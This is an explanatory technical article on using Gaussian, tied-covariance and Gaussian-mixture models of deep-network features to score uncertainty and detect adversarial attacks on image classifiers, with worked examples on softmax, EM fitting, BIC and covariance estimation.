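# Gaussian and Gaussian-mixture models of deep-network features as uncertainty scores under adversarial attack

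## Softmax confidence and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most are now deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations with settings learned from labelled pictures. The network also gives a number between 0 and 1 that users tend to read as its confidence in the class. This number is often useful on ordinary pictures, but it can be close to 1 for a wrong class when someone has altered the picture to fool the network.

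One proposed remedy estimates uncertainty from the network's features, the values computed in its internal layers, instead of from its outputs. It fits a Gaussian, or a weighted sum of several Gaussians, to the features of each class's training images. If a new image's features are improbable under these distributions, the method treats the network's prediction as uncertain.

### From pixels to a probability

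CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, including trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it enters the network as 3,072 numbers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative results with zero. A layer's output for an input x is a vector called a feature, written f(x). The last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. The layer before it is the penultimate layer, and its features are the last layer's only input.

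The softmax function then turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose there are three classes, truck, ship and frog, with logits (4, 1, 0). The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probability of truck is 54.6/58.3 = 0.936. This largest probability is the softmax confidence. Multiplying every logit by three gives (12, 3, 0), which leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the probability of truck to 0.9999.

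Adding the same amount to every logit, however, does not change the softmax output. The logits (104, 101, 100) and (−6, −9, −10) both give 0.936 again, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An input that fits truck badly and the other classes even worse therefore gets the same confidence as an input that fits truck well, provided the gaps between the logits match.

Many papers report entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, instead of the top probability. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely (1.10 for three classes). In the example, tripling the logits lowers it from 0.27 to about 0.001. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* that scaling up the logits lowers the entropy without changing the top class.

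This calculation does not take into account how similar the new picture is to the training pictures. Each logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate features plus a constant. If a feature vector points in the usual direction for trucks but is three times as long, the gaps between its logits are roughly three times as wide. The network is then nearly fully confident, even if no training picture ever produced such a vector.

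### How attackers alter a picture

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call x′ an adversarial example if it is close to a natural input x but the network assigns it a different class. The attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do. "Close" usually means that the Euclidean distance between the two images (the L2 norm) is small, or that the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ norm) is small.

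Small changes are enough because the network has so many inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a single weighted sum. If each of n inputs shifts by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. With 3,072 inputs, an average magnitude of 0.1 and a shift of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the sum rises by about 3, which would erase truck's lead over ship in the example above. The paper's best-known figure, reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), shows a panda that the network labels a gibbon after each pixel value changes by 0.007, too little for a person to notice.

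*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) briefly defines the five attacks that recur in the literature on detection.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow's paper, computes once how the classifier's loss (its training error) responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ loss).
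- The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats that step many times with a smaller step size.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) also repeats it, but starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the original and pulls the picture back whenever a step leaves that region.
- DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as locally flat, steps straight towards the nearest one, and repeats until the label flips.
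- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for a picture that minimises the squared distance from the original plus a penalty, and the penalty shrinks as the target class's logit overtakes all the others.

FGSM, BIM and PGD try to increase the classifier's loss as much as possible within a fixed perturbation budget, while DeepFool and CW look for the smallest change that flips the label. This difference affects any confidence score. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so its images tend to end up deep inside a wrong class. DeepFool stops just across a boundary, where two classes almost tie. Logits of (3, 3.01, 0), for example, give a top probability of only 0.49, which even a plain threshold on softmax confidence would catch. CW can produce either kind of example, depending on a setting, κ, that controls how far the target class's logit must exceed the others. At κ = 0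 it produces what Carlini and Wagner call a low-confidence example, which only just gets the wrong label, and larger values give high-confidence ones. Testing only on DeepFool would therefore overstate how well softmax confidence detects attacks in general, and testing only on PGD would understate it.

Researchers found early on that networks misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to attack a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. A similar network on CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Adding attacked images to the training data cut the error rate on attacked MNIST images to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was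 still 81.4%.

### What the attacker knows

The gradient in these formulas depends on the classifier's weights, so the attacker needs those weights or a good substitute. If the attacker has the weights themselves, the attack is called white-box. The term becomes ambiguous when a detector (any score that flags suspicious inputs) is used alongside the classifier, because the attacker may know everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector.

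Aldahdooh and colleagues describe an attacker's knowledge of the classifier as "white-box", "gray-box" or "black-box", and knowledge of the detector as "zero", "limited" or "perfect". Other papers merge the two scales. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) calls an attacker "black-box" if they are unaware of the detector and "white-box" if they know both the classifier and the detector. PGD that uses the classifier's true gradients but ignores the detector is therefore a white-box attack in the first paper and a black-box attack in the second. Readers have to check which definition a paper uses when its abstract claims robustness to white-box attacks.

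A detector-unaware attack targets only the classifier, even if the attacker knows the classifier completely. A detector-aware attack also tries to keep the uncertainty score within its usual range, typically by adding a term for that score to the attacker's objective. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attack is also detector-aware, because the attacker knows the type of detector, though not its parameters, and develops the attack against their own copy.

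An attacker can target the uncertainty score directly. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) did this to a small Bayesian neural network, which averages its predictions over many plausible settings of its weights. They trained it on MNIST and confirmed that entropy was low on digits and higher on notMNIST, a set of images of letters. Then they altered the images to raise entropy on the digits and lower it on the letters. Changes with an L2 norm of 0.5 nearly erased the difference between the two sets. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering the entropy of letters, which somewhat favors the defender, since an attacker who wants a bad input to pass unnoticed has to lower its entropy. They also note that most robustness tests of Bayesian models use attacks that target only the prediction, so a good result in such a test is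 little evidence of robustness to attacks on the uncertainty.

### How researchers grade a detector

Suppose a detector gives each input a confidence score, where a low score means the input is suspicious. Four clean images score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and four attacked images score 7, 4, 2 and 1.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random clean image scores higher than a random attacked one. The four clean and four attacked images here form 16 pairs. The clean images with scores 9 and 8 each outscore all four attacked images, the one with score 6 outscores three, and the one with score 3 outscores two. The clean image scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 81%. Random scores would give 50% on average. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged.

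An AUROC below 50% means that attacked images tend to score higher than clean ones. Swapping the two groups in the example gives 3 out of 16, or 19%. Such a score still carries information, since reversing its sign would turn 19% back into 81%. But the defender would have to know in advance that an attack was coming and that it would raise the score. The reversed score could fail badly on unfamiliar but unattacked inputs, or under a weaker attack. Softmax confidence did rise under attack in a 2019 experiment on video.

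A deployed detector needs a threshold, which determines its false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs it wrongly flags. If the detector flags every image that scores below 3, it catches two of the four attacked images with no false positives. If it flags everything below 5, it catches three and wrongly flags one clean image, so the detection rate is 75% at a false-positive rate of 25%. Catching the attacked image that scored 7 would mean flagging half the clean ones. Papers often report the detection rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 5%, so that a high detection rate can't come from a threshold that flags too many clean images to be usable. Carlini and Wagner found that two detectors built from extra neural-network training needed a 40% false-positive rate to catch 70% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, and they considered that alone a failure.

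AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is based on precision, the share of flagged images that were really attacked. If we go up the list from the lowest score and compute this share at each attacked image, counting every image so far as flagged, we get 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6, which average 85%. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the ratio of clean to attacked images. With ten clean images at each of the clean scores instead of one, the AUROC stays at 81% while the AUPR drops to 60%, because the same threshold produces ten times as many false alarms. (Random scores would give roughly 50% in the balanced case and 9% in the other.) An AUPR from a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked images can therefore be much higher than the same detector would get where attacks are rare. AUPR also depends on which group a paper treats as the one to detect, and papers differ on this.

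### What attacks do to a model's expressed uncertainty

In most recent measurements, attacking an image does not make the network less confident, even though the attacked image is a strange input.

Lu and colleagues attacked CLIP, a network trained on pairs of pictures and captions that classifies a picture by comparing it with a sentence for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog." They used PGD, CW and AutoAttack (a standard battery of several strong attacks) on 16 image collections, running each for 100 steps and changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. Average accuracy fell from 64% to about 4% under CW and below 1% under AutoAttack. Entropy also fell on most of the collections under all three attacks, which means the model became more confident even though nearly all its predictions were wrong.

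CLIP's design helps explain how such a small change can do this. It computes each logit by dividing the cosine similarity between picture and sentence, which lies between −1 and 1, by a temperature that can be as small as 0.01. At that temperature, similarities of 0.29, 0.26 and 0.25 become logits of 29, 26 and 25, which have the same gaps as (4, 1, 0) and so give the same top probability of 0.936. An attacker who shifts the similarities by a few hundredths can widen those gaps enough to raise the top probability to 0.9999.

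The pattern also appears in ordinary classifiers. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, sorted clean and PGD-attacked images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by entropy. The error rate on clean images was low at low entropy and rose as entropy increased, but the error rate on attacked images was high even in the lowest entropy range. Across seven kinds of attack, greater strength was correlated with lower entropy, and DeepFool was among the weaker attacks. This correlation partly follows from how they measured strength. They used the classifier's loss, which is large only when the right class gets almost no probability. The error rates at low entropy are better evidence because they don't depend on that measure.

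How far entropy falls under attack depends on the network and on how well the attack works against it. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares two training methods for the same six-layer network on CIFAR-10. Under PGD, the conventionally trained network tended to give sharply peaked wrong answers, along the lines of (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). The network trained by reinforcement learning, which samples an answer and learns from a reward, gave flatter ones, closer to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Much of this extra uncertainty may be due to PGD working poorly against the second network, whose gradients pointed in inconsistent directions from one step to the next. Its accuracy under PGD was 56%, against 5% for the conventional network, but under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks the two were almost level, at 17% and 15%.

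Adversarial attacks commonly lower a network's uncertainty, but they can also raise it. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) tested a classifier for landmines and unexploded ordnance with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures uncertainty as the disagreement between runs. The classifier first labelled an image correctly with a low uncertainty of 0.222. FGSM and PGD both made it mislabel the image and markedly raised the uncertainty, PGD more than FGSM. The demonstration covers a handful of images, and its uncertainty measure differs from the entropy of a single run.

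## Three distributions for the features of a class

A network trained on CIFAR-10 turns each of the 5,000 training pictures of trucks into a feature vector, and these vectors form a cloud. To decide whether a new picture's features are unusual for a truck, we need a formula for how dense the cloud is at any point. Researchers have mostly used three formulas, all built from the Gaussian, or bell curve.

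In one dimension, a mean and a variance define a Gaussian. For n features, the mean becomes a vector μ of n numbers and the variance becomes an n-by-n covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each feature, and its other entries record how far each pair of features rises and falls together. The density at a feature vector f is

N(f | μ, Σ) = (2π)^(−n/2) · det(Σ)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

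The determinant det(Σ) grows with the volume of the cloud, and the factors before the exponential make the total probability equal 1. The expression (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean relative to the spread in each direction. If two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 1, moving 2 units from the mean along the first gives a squared distance of 4/4 = 1, while moving 2 units along the second gives 4/1 = 4.

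### Tied and separate covariances

The simplest model gives every class a Gaussian with its own mean but makes all classes share one covariance matrix. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, estimate it from N training pictures, N_c of them in class c:

μ_c = (1/N_c) · sum of f(x_i) over the pictures in class c

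Σ = (1/N) · sum of (f(x_i) − μ_c)(f(x_i) − μ_c)ᵀ over all pictures, each with the mean of its own class

These are maximum-likelihood estimates, which means that no other tied Gaussians make the training features more probable. The formula uses each picture's deviation from its own class's mean, so the distances between classes don't inflate Σ. The tied matrix is the average of the classes' covariance matrices, weighted by class size.

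Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, skip that averaging in their second model, so each class keeps its own matrix:

Σ_c = (1/N_c) · sum of (f(x_i) − μ_c)(f(x_i) − μ_c)ᵀ over the pictures in class c

An example with one feature shows how tied and separate variances differ. Suppose the training trucks have feature values 1, 2 and 3, and the ships have 4, 8 and 12. The means are 2 and 8, and the variances are 0.67 and 10.67, so the tied variance is their average, 5.67. A new picture with feature value 5 is 3 units from both means. With the tied variance, its squared Mahalanobis distance is 9/5.67 = 1.6 from both classes, so the distance doesn't favor either class. With separate variances, the squared distance is 9/0.67 = 13.5 from the trucks and 9/10.67 = 0.8 from the ships, so the picture would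 be very unusual for a truck but ordinary for a ship.

Either model can also act as a classifier by picking the class under which the features are most probable. With tied covariances, this is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), and the boundaries between classes are straight lines or planes. With separate covariances, it is quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), which allows curved boundaries. In the example, with equally common classes, LDA classifies features below 5 as trucks and those above 5 as ships. QDA assigns the interval from about −0.5 to 3.7 to trucks and everything outside it to ships. A feature of −3 therefore counts as a ship, because the trucks cluster too tightly to produce it.

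### Mixtures, and how to fit them

A single Gaussian has one peak and falls away evenly around it. If the trucks' features form two clumps, say pickups and lorries, the peak may lie in the empty space between them. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) adds up M Gaussians for one class:

p(f | c) = π_1 N(f | μ_1, Σ_1) + … + π_M N(f | μ_M, Σ_M)

The weights π_k are positive and add up to 1, and each class has its own weights, means and matrices. With M = 1, the mixture is the Gaussian with a separate covariance.

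The expectation-maximisation algorithm (EM) fits the mixture by alternating between estimating which clump each training picture belongs to and estimating the Gaussians. It is needed because nobody has labelled the clumps, so there is no direct formula for the best mixture. EM runs separately on the features f_1, …, f_N of each class.

1. Choose starting values for the weights, means and covariance matrices, for instance from a quick clustering of the features.
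2. In the expectation step, compute how much of each picture belongs to each component: r_ik = π_k N(f_i | μ_k, Σ_k) / (π_1 N(f_i | μ_1, Σ_1) + … + π_M N(f_i | μ_M, Σ_M)).
3. In the maximisation step, re-estimate each component from all the pictures, weighted by these shares. With R_k as the sum of r_ik over the pictures, the new weight is R_k/N, the new mean is the sum of r_ik f_i divided by R_k, and the new covariance matrix is the sum of r_ik (f_i − μ_k)(f_i − μ_k)ᵀ divided by R_k.
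4. Repeat the two steps until the likelihood of the training features stops rising.

In a one-dimensional example with five features, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 8, two components start at means 2 and 7, both with variance 1 and weight ½. The expectation step assigns 1 and 2 almost wholly to the lower component, and 7 and 8 almost wholly to the upper one. It assigns 92% of the feature at 4 to the lower component and 8% to the upper one. The maximisation step then moves the lower mean to 2.29 and the upper one to 7.37. The lower component's variance rises to 1.52 because it now includes most of the feature at 4, while the upper one's falls to 0.67. The weights become 0.58 and 0.42, and the next round starts from these values.

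An EM iteration never lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can converge to a local maximum rather than the global one. People therefore often run it from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

EM can't choose M, because extra components can always raise the likelihood of the training features. Ahuja and colleagues choose it with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), as do Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*. It charges a price for every free number in the model:

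BIC = p · log N − 2 · log L

Here p is the number of free parameters, N the number of training images in the class and L the likelihood that EM reached. The modeller fits mixtures with one, two and more components, and keeps the one with the lowest BIC.

BIC's penalty for an extra component rises steeply with the number of features. With n features, each extra component needs one weight, n numbers for its mean and n(n+1)/2 for its covariance matrix. For two features that makes 6 numbers, so with 5,000 pictures another component improves the BIC if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 26. The last hidden layer of Lee and colleagues' ResNet (a widely used type of image network) has 512 features. An extra component there needs 131,841 numbers and has to raise the log-likelihood by about 561,000, or 112 per picture. BIC will often select very few components in such a layer, unless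 the modeller first reduces the number of features or simplifies the covariance matrices. It also scores a mixture only on how well it describes clean pictures, so the mixture it selects may not be the best one for detecting attacks.

One simplification is a diagonal covariance matrix, which treats the features within a component as uncorrelated and needs only n numbers for n features. A full matrix also becomes singular (impossible to invert) when a component has too few pictures for its number of features. Miller and colleagues used full matrices for the penultimate layer and diagonal ones for the pooling layers, which shrink the image by keeping the largest value in each small patch.

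### Why softmax points to tied covariances

The argument for sharing one matrix is that tied Gaussians lead exactly to the softmax formula. Lee and colleagues set out the derivation, which starts from Bayes' rule. Let β_c be the prior of class c, the share of pictures that belong to it. The probability of class c given the features f is then

P(c | f) = β_c N(f | μ_c, Σ) / (sum of β_j N(f | μ_j, Σ) over all classes j)

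The logarithm of the numerator, with the square multiplied out, is

log β_c + μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ f − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c − ½ fᵀ Σ⁻¹ f + constant

The quadratic term −½ fᵀ Σ⁻¹ f contains no μ_c, so it is the same for every class, and so is the constant. Both appear in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and they cancel. What remains for each class is a weighted sum of the features plus a number, w_cᵀ f + b_c, with

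w_c = Σ⁻¹ μ_c and b_c = log β_c − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c

That is a logit, and P(c | f) is the softmax of these logits. If the penultimate features are Gaussian with a tied covariance, a last layer with these weights gives exactly the right probabilities.

Suppose there is one feature, trucks and ships have equal priors, and the feature has variance 2 in both classes, with mean 0 for trucks and 4 for ships. The weights are then 0 for trucks and 2 for ships, and b_c is 4 lower for ships. If a picture's feature is 3, its ship logit exceeds its truck logit by 2·3 − 4 = 2, so the probability of ship is 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. Computing the probability from the two Gaussian densities gives the same number.

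If each class has its own covariance, the term −½ fᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ f differs between classes and no longer cancels. The logits are then quadratic in the features, and an ordinary linear last layer cannot compute them. So if the features were exactly Gaussian with unequal covariances, the network's softmax probabilities would have to be somewhat wrong. This is a weak objection to the model, because training rarely makes a network's probabilities exact.

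### Why the argument does not run backwards

Lee and colleagues start from a network that already has a softmax layer and suggest that its features "might" follow tied Gaussians. The derivation doesn't imply this, because many other distributions lead to the same softmax probabilities.

To see this, multiply the density of every class by the same positive function h(f), then divide by whatever number Z_c makes each class's total probability 1 again:

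q(f | c) = h(f) N(f | μ_c, Σ) / Z_c

In Bayes' rule, h(f) cancels just as the quadratic term did. If Z_c is the same for every class, the class probabilities do not change. If it differs, making the priors proportional to β_c Z_c restores them. The function h can therefore give the class feature distributions almost any shape, and this cannot be detected from the softmax output.

We can build such a case by adding a second feature to the trucks and ships. It starts with mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes and is independent of the first feature, so it has no effect on the class probabilities. We then choose an h that depends only on the second feature and moves its values into two clumps, around −10 and +10. Z_c is 1 for both classes, and a picture whose first feature is 3 still has a 0.88 probability of being a ship. But neither class is Gaussian any more. A single Gaussian fitted to the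 ships would peak where the second feature is 0, and almost no ships have features near there. A GMM with two components would fit them properly.

The example also weakens Lee and colleagues' evidence for their assumption. They classified test pictures by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and matched the softmax accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). In their two-dimensional map of the CIFAR-10 features, the ten classes formed separate clusters. Both results show that the network separates the classes well. But a tied-Gaussian classifier would also match softmax on the two-clump ships and trucks, because their first feature is unchanged, even though the fitted density is badly wrong there.

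Experiments confirm that one density model can classify better than another yet describe the features less well. Ahuja and colleagues classified MNIST digits using densities fitted to the features of three layers. At the layer furthest from the output, tied Gaussians classified 98.3% of the digits correctly and GMMs only 86.0%, but the GMMs were far better at telling FGSM images from clean ones.

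### The case for dropping the tied assumption

To support their objection, Ahuja and colleagues trained a small network to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart and plotted the two logits it produced for each image. The logits for one digit were visibly more spread out than those for the other and formed a different shape, so using one covariance matrix for both digits would fit them poorly.

The plot shows logits rather than penultimate features, but it is still evidence against Lee and colleagues' assumption that classes have the same covariance in the penultimate features. The logits are weighted sums of those features, so two classes with the same covariance in the features would also have the same covariance in the logits. Unequal spreads in the logits therefore imply unequal spreads one layer earlier. The plot covers only one tiny network with two classes, so it shows that the assumption can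 fail, but not how badly it fails in larger networks.

Separate covariances would fix that problem but still leave every class with one peak. To argue for mixtures, Ahuja and colleagues draw points scattered along the edge of an ellipse. A single Gaussian puts its peak in the empty middle, while a ten-component GMM follows the edge but needs 59 free parameters instead of 5. They chose this shape because high-dimensional natural data often lie on or near a thin curved surface. The points are artificial, so the drawing does not show whether real features are distributed this way.

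Their last objection is that the derivation applies only to the features that the softmax layer receives as input. Outputs of earlier layers go through further nonlinear steps before any softmax, so we could not infer the shape of their distributions even from a perfect softmax at the end. This matters because Lee and colleagues fit tied Gaussians at many layers and combine the scores. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published their paper, had raised the same doubt and also asked why every class should have the same covariance matrix. In Ahuja and colleagues' tests, the average benefit of the more flexible models grew with distance from the output, as we would expect if this objection is right.

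Many inner layers replace negative values with zero, so their features can't be Gaussian, because a Gaussian always gives some probability to negative values. Miller and colleagues instead take the logarithm of every feature and fit a GMM to the results, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal mixture to the original features. These layers produce many exact zeros, which have no logarithm and need a small adjustment. In their experiments, the log-normal mixture worked better than an ordinary GMM.

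### How the idea developed

Miller and colleagues trace the approach to a 2017 paper by Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, the earliest they knew of to model the joint density of a deep layer's features. It used a kernel density on the penultimate layer. A kernel density places a small round Gaussian on every training picture of a class and averages them:

KD(x) = (1/N_c) · sum of k(f(x_i), f(x)) over the pictures in class c, where k(a, b) is proportional to exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ²)

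A kernel density estimate is a GMM with one component per training image and a single width σ for all of them. It can fit a distribution of any shape, but it uses the same width in every direction and requires keeping every training image. Feinman and colleagues treated a new image as suspicious if its density was low under the class that the network predicted. This worked poorly by itself, so they trained a second classifier on clean and attacked images, with the density as one of its inputs.

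Also in 2017, *DeepFense*, by Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, tried to make the features fit the model better. They copied the network and trained the copy a little further, with an extra penalty that pulled each picture's features towards the centre of its class and pushed them away from the other centres. They call the result a GMM, though each class has only one centre. The detector flags a picture if its features lie too far from that centre. *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* (2020) takes a similar approach, but trains the classifier from the start with a loss that favours Gaussian clusters.

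Miller and colleagues replaced the kernels with proper mixtures, modelled several layers, and changed the test to compare the feature densities with the network's softmax output. If an attacker makes small changes to a ship so that the network labels it a truck, its features may be unusual for a truck and still look much like a ship's. Their detector therefore takes the predicted class and, among the other classes, the one with the highest density. It rescales the two densities to add up to 1, giving a pair P, and does the same with the two softmax probabilities, giving a pair Q. It then computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, P_1 log(P_1/Q_1) + P_2 log(P_2/Q_2). If the rescaled densities are 0.8 for ship and 0.2 for truck, while the softmax values are 0.01 and 0.99, the divergence is 3.2. If the two pairs are identical, it is zero. With several layers, the detector uses the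 largest divergence.

Because of the rescaling, P does not change if both densities fall by the same factor. A picture far from every class can therefore pass if the two classifiers agree about it, whereas a plain log-likelihood score would flag it.

On this test, with FGSM attacks on MNIST, GMMs on the penultimate layer had an AUROC of 99.2%, compared with 97.0% for kernels. The researchers then retrained the network on noisy digits and added noise with the same mean and variance as the attack's changes to the clean test images. In this harder test, kernels scored 90.5% and GMMs 87.0%. Adding the pooling layer raised the AUROC to 95.7%, so information from a second layer helped more than the choice of density.

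*Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties* (Zheng and Hong, 2018) describes a simpler design called I-defender, which uses EM to fit one GMM per class to the outputs of the fully connected hidden layers, where every output depends on every input. It leaves out the convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, because their outputs depend on where objects appear and are harder to model. I-defender treats an image as suspicious if the density of its features under a class's GMM falls below that class's threshold. Zheng and Hong model features instead of pixels because, they argue, hidden layers usually have far fewer dimensions than the image and simpler distributions.

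I-defender needs no attacked images for training. On CIFAR-10, Zheng and Hong compared it with a detector network that other researchers had trained on one iterative attack. The detector network did better on that attack, with an AUROC of 98% against 81% for I-defender. On DeepFool, which the detector network was not trained on, its AUROC fell to 49%, no better than guessing, while I-defender scored 88%.

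Lee and colleagues published their tied Gaussians the same year. They use much simpler densities than I-defender does, but they train a small classifier on clean and attacked images to combine the layers. Aldahdooh and colleagues accordingly list the Mahalanobis and kernel-density detectors as supervised methods and GMMs as unsupervised. A difference in results between a supervised and an unsupervised detector can therefore come from the training data as much as from the density.

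A NIPS 2018 reviewer of I-defender asked whether modeling the hidden features differently would change the results. Ahuja and colleagues tested this the following year by fitting all three distributions to the same layers of the same networks.

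## Estimating the distributions from limited data

A more flexible distribution has more parameters to estimate from the same training images. The means are easy to estimate because each has only one parameter per feature. The main difficulty is estimating the covariance matrices, because the Gaussian density uses their inverse and determinant, and an estimate from too few images has no inverse.

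### Too many parameters, too few pictures

Suppose two pictures of trucks have the feature vectors (1, 2) and (3, 4). Their mean is (2, 3), and they deviate from it by (−1, −1) and (1, 1). All four entries of the covariance matrix are 1, so its determinant is 1·1 − 1·1 = 0 and it has no inverse. The estimated variance perpendicular to the line through the two pictures is zero, so any new picture off that line would count as infinitely far from the class, even if it showed an ordinary truck.

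A covariance matrix estimated from M pictures has rank at most M − 1, where the rank is the number of independent directions in which the estimated variance is not zero. Ahuja and colleagues give the limit as M, but the deviations from the mean add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others. With n features, the matrix needs rank n to be invertible, and therefore at least n + 1 pictures. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class, so a separate covariance matrix for each class can't be inverted with 512 features. A tied matrix pools the 50,000 pictures from all classes, so the number of pictures doesn't prevent inverting it.

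A covariance matrix for n features has n(n+1)/2 distinct entries, so 512 features require 131,328 parameters. Using a separate matrix for each of ten classes raises the total to 1,313,280, and using a five-component mixture for each class, with a separate matrix per component, raises it to 6,566,400. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, or about ten per feature for estimating each class's matrix. If the five components of a mixture share these images equally, each gets 1,000, or about two per feature.

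With 1,000 pictures, the estimated covariance matrix has an inverse, but an inaccurate one. If the features are Gaussian with a true variance of 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts estimated variances from about 0.08 to 2.9, depending on the direction. Inverting 0.08 gives a weight of about 12, so a deviation in that direction counts about 12 times as much as it should. With 5,000 pictures, the estimates range from 0.46 to 1.74.

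The fitted Gaussian also matches its training pictures better than new ones. With 512 features, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of the training pictures is always exactly 512. For new clean pictures of the same class, it is about 571 if the Gaussian was fitted to 5,000 pictures and about 1,055 if it was fitted to 1,000. A threshold based on the training pictures would therefore flag far too many new clean ones. One per-class detector calibrated on its own training data had a false-positive rate of 77%.

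In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on parts of Dirty-MNIST, a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits, and fitted one Gaussian per class to its features. The average log-density of the test images was about −270 trillion with 1% of the data, −79 trillion with 2%, and −1,279 with 10%. Mukhoti and colleagues take the trend as a sign that the density measures the kind of uncertainty that more data removes. Much of the jump between 2% and 10% is probably due to rank, because a covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than features is singular. The full set has 120,000 images in ten classes, so 2% gives about 240 per class, fewer than the 512 features a ResNet-18 normally has, while 10% gives about 1,200. Rank can't be the whole explanation, however, because 10% of CIFAR-10 is only 500 images per class, also fewer than 512, and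 the average there was −1,715.

### Fewer features or simpler matrices

The number of covariance parameters grows with the square of the number of features, so reducing the features saves a lot. These are the counts for ten classes:

| Features and type of matrix | Tied | Separate | Five-component mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512, full | 131,328 | 1,313,280 | 6,566,400 |
| 128, full | 8,256 | 82,560 | 412,800 |
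| 29, full | 435 | 4,350 | 21,750 |
| 512, diagonal | 512 | 5,120 | 25,600 |

Average pooling is the crudest way to reduce the number of features. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of values for each of its filters, and pooling replaces each small patch of the grid with its average. Ahuja and colleagues pool by a factor of 4, which they chose by trial, mainly to save computation. Different patches can have the same average. For example, (1, 3, 5, 7) and (4, 4, 4, 4) both become 4. An attack that raises some values in a patch and lowers others by the same total therefore does not change the pooled features.

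Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the training features vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. We keep the first few directions, discard the rest, and describe each image by its position along those we kept. Ahuja and colleagues keep enough directions to retain 99.5% of the total variance, which sometimes cuts the number of features by up to 90%.

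*Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) measured how many dimensions the features occupy. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the modelled layer closest to the output has 512 features, but the matrix of all training features has rank 85. CIFAR-10 has far more than 512 training images, so the low rank comes from the network rather than a shortage of data, and even a tied covariance matrix for all 512 features would be singular. PCA that retains 99.5% of the variance reduces these features to 29 dimensions. The reduction is much smaller in layers further from the output, where PCA keeps 239 of 256 dimensions in one layer and 463 of 512 in another.

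The 0.5% of variance that PCA discards can include much of the variance within each class. Suppose trucks and ships are equally common, and their means are −10 and +10 on the first feature and 0 on the second. Within each class, the first feature has variance 1 and the second 0.4. Across both classes, the first feature's variance is 101 because it includes the gap between the class means. That is 99.6% of the total, so PCA drops the second feature, even though it holds 29% of the variance within each class.

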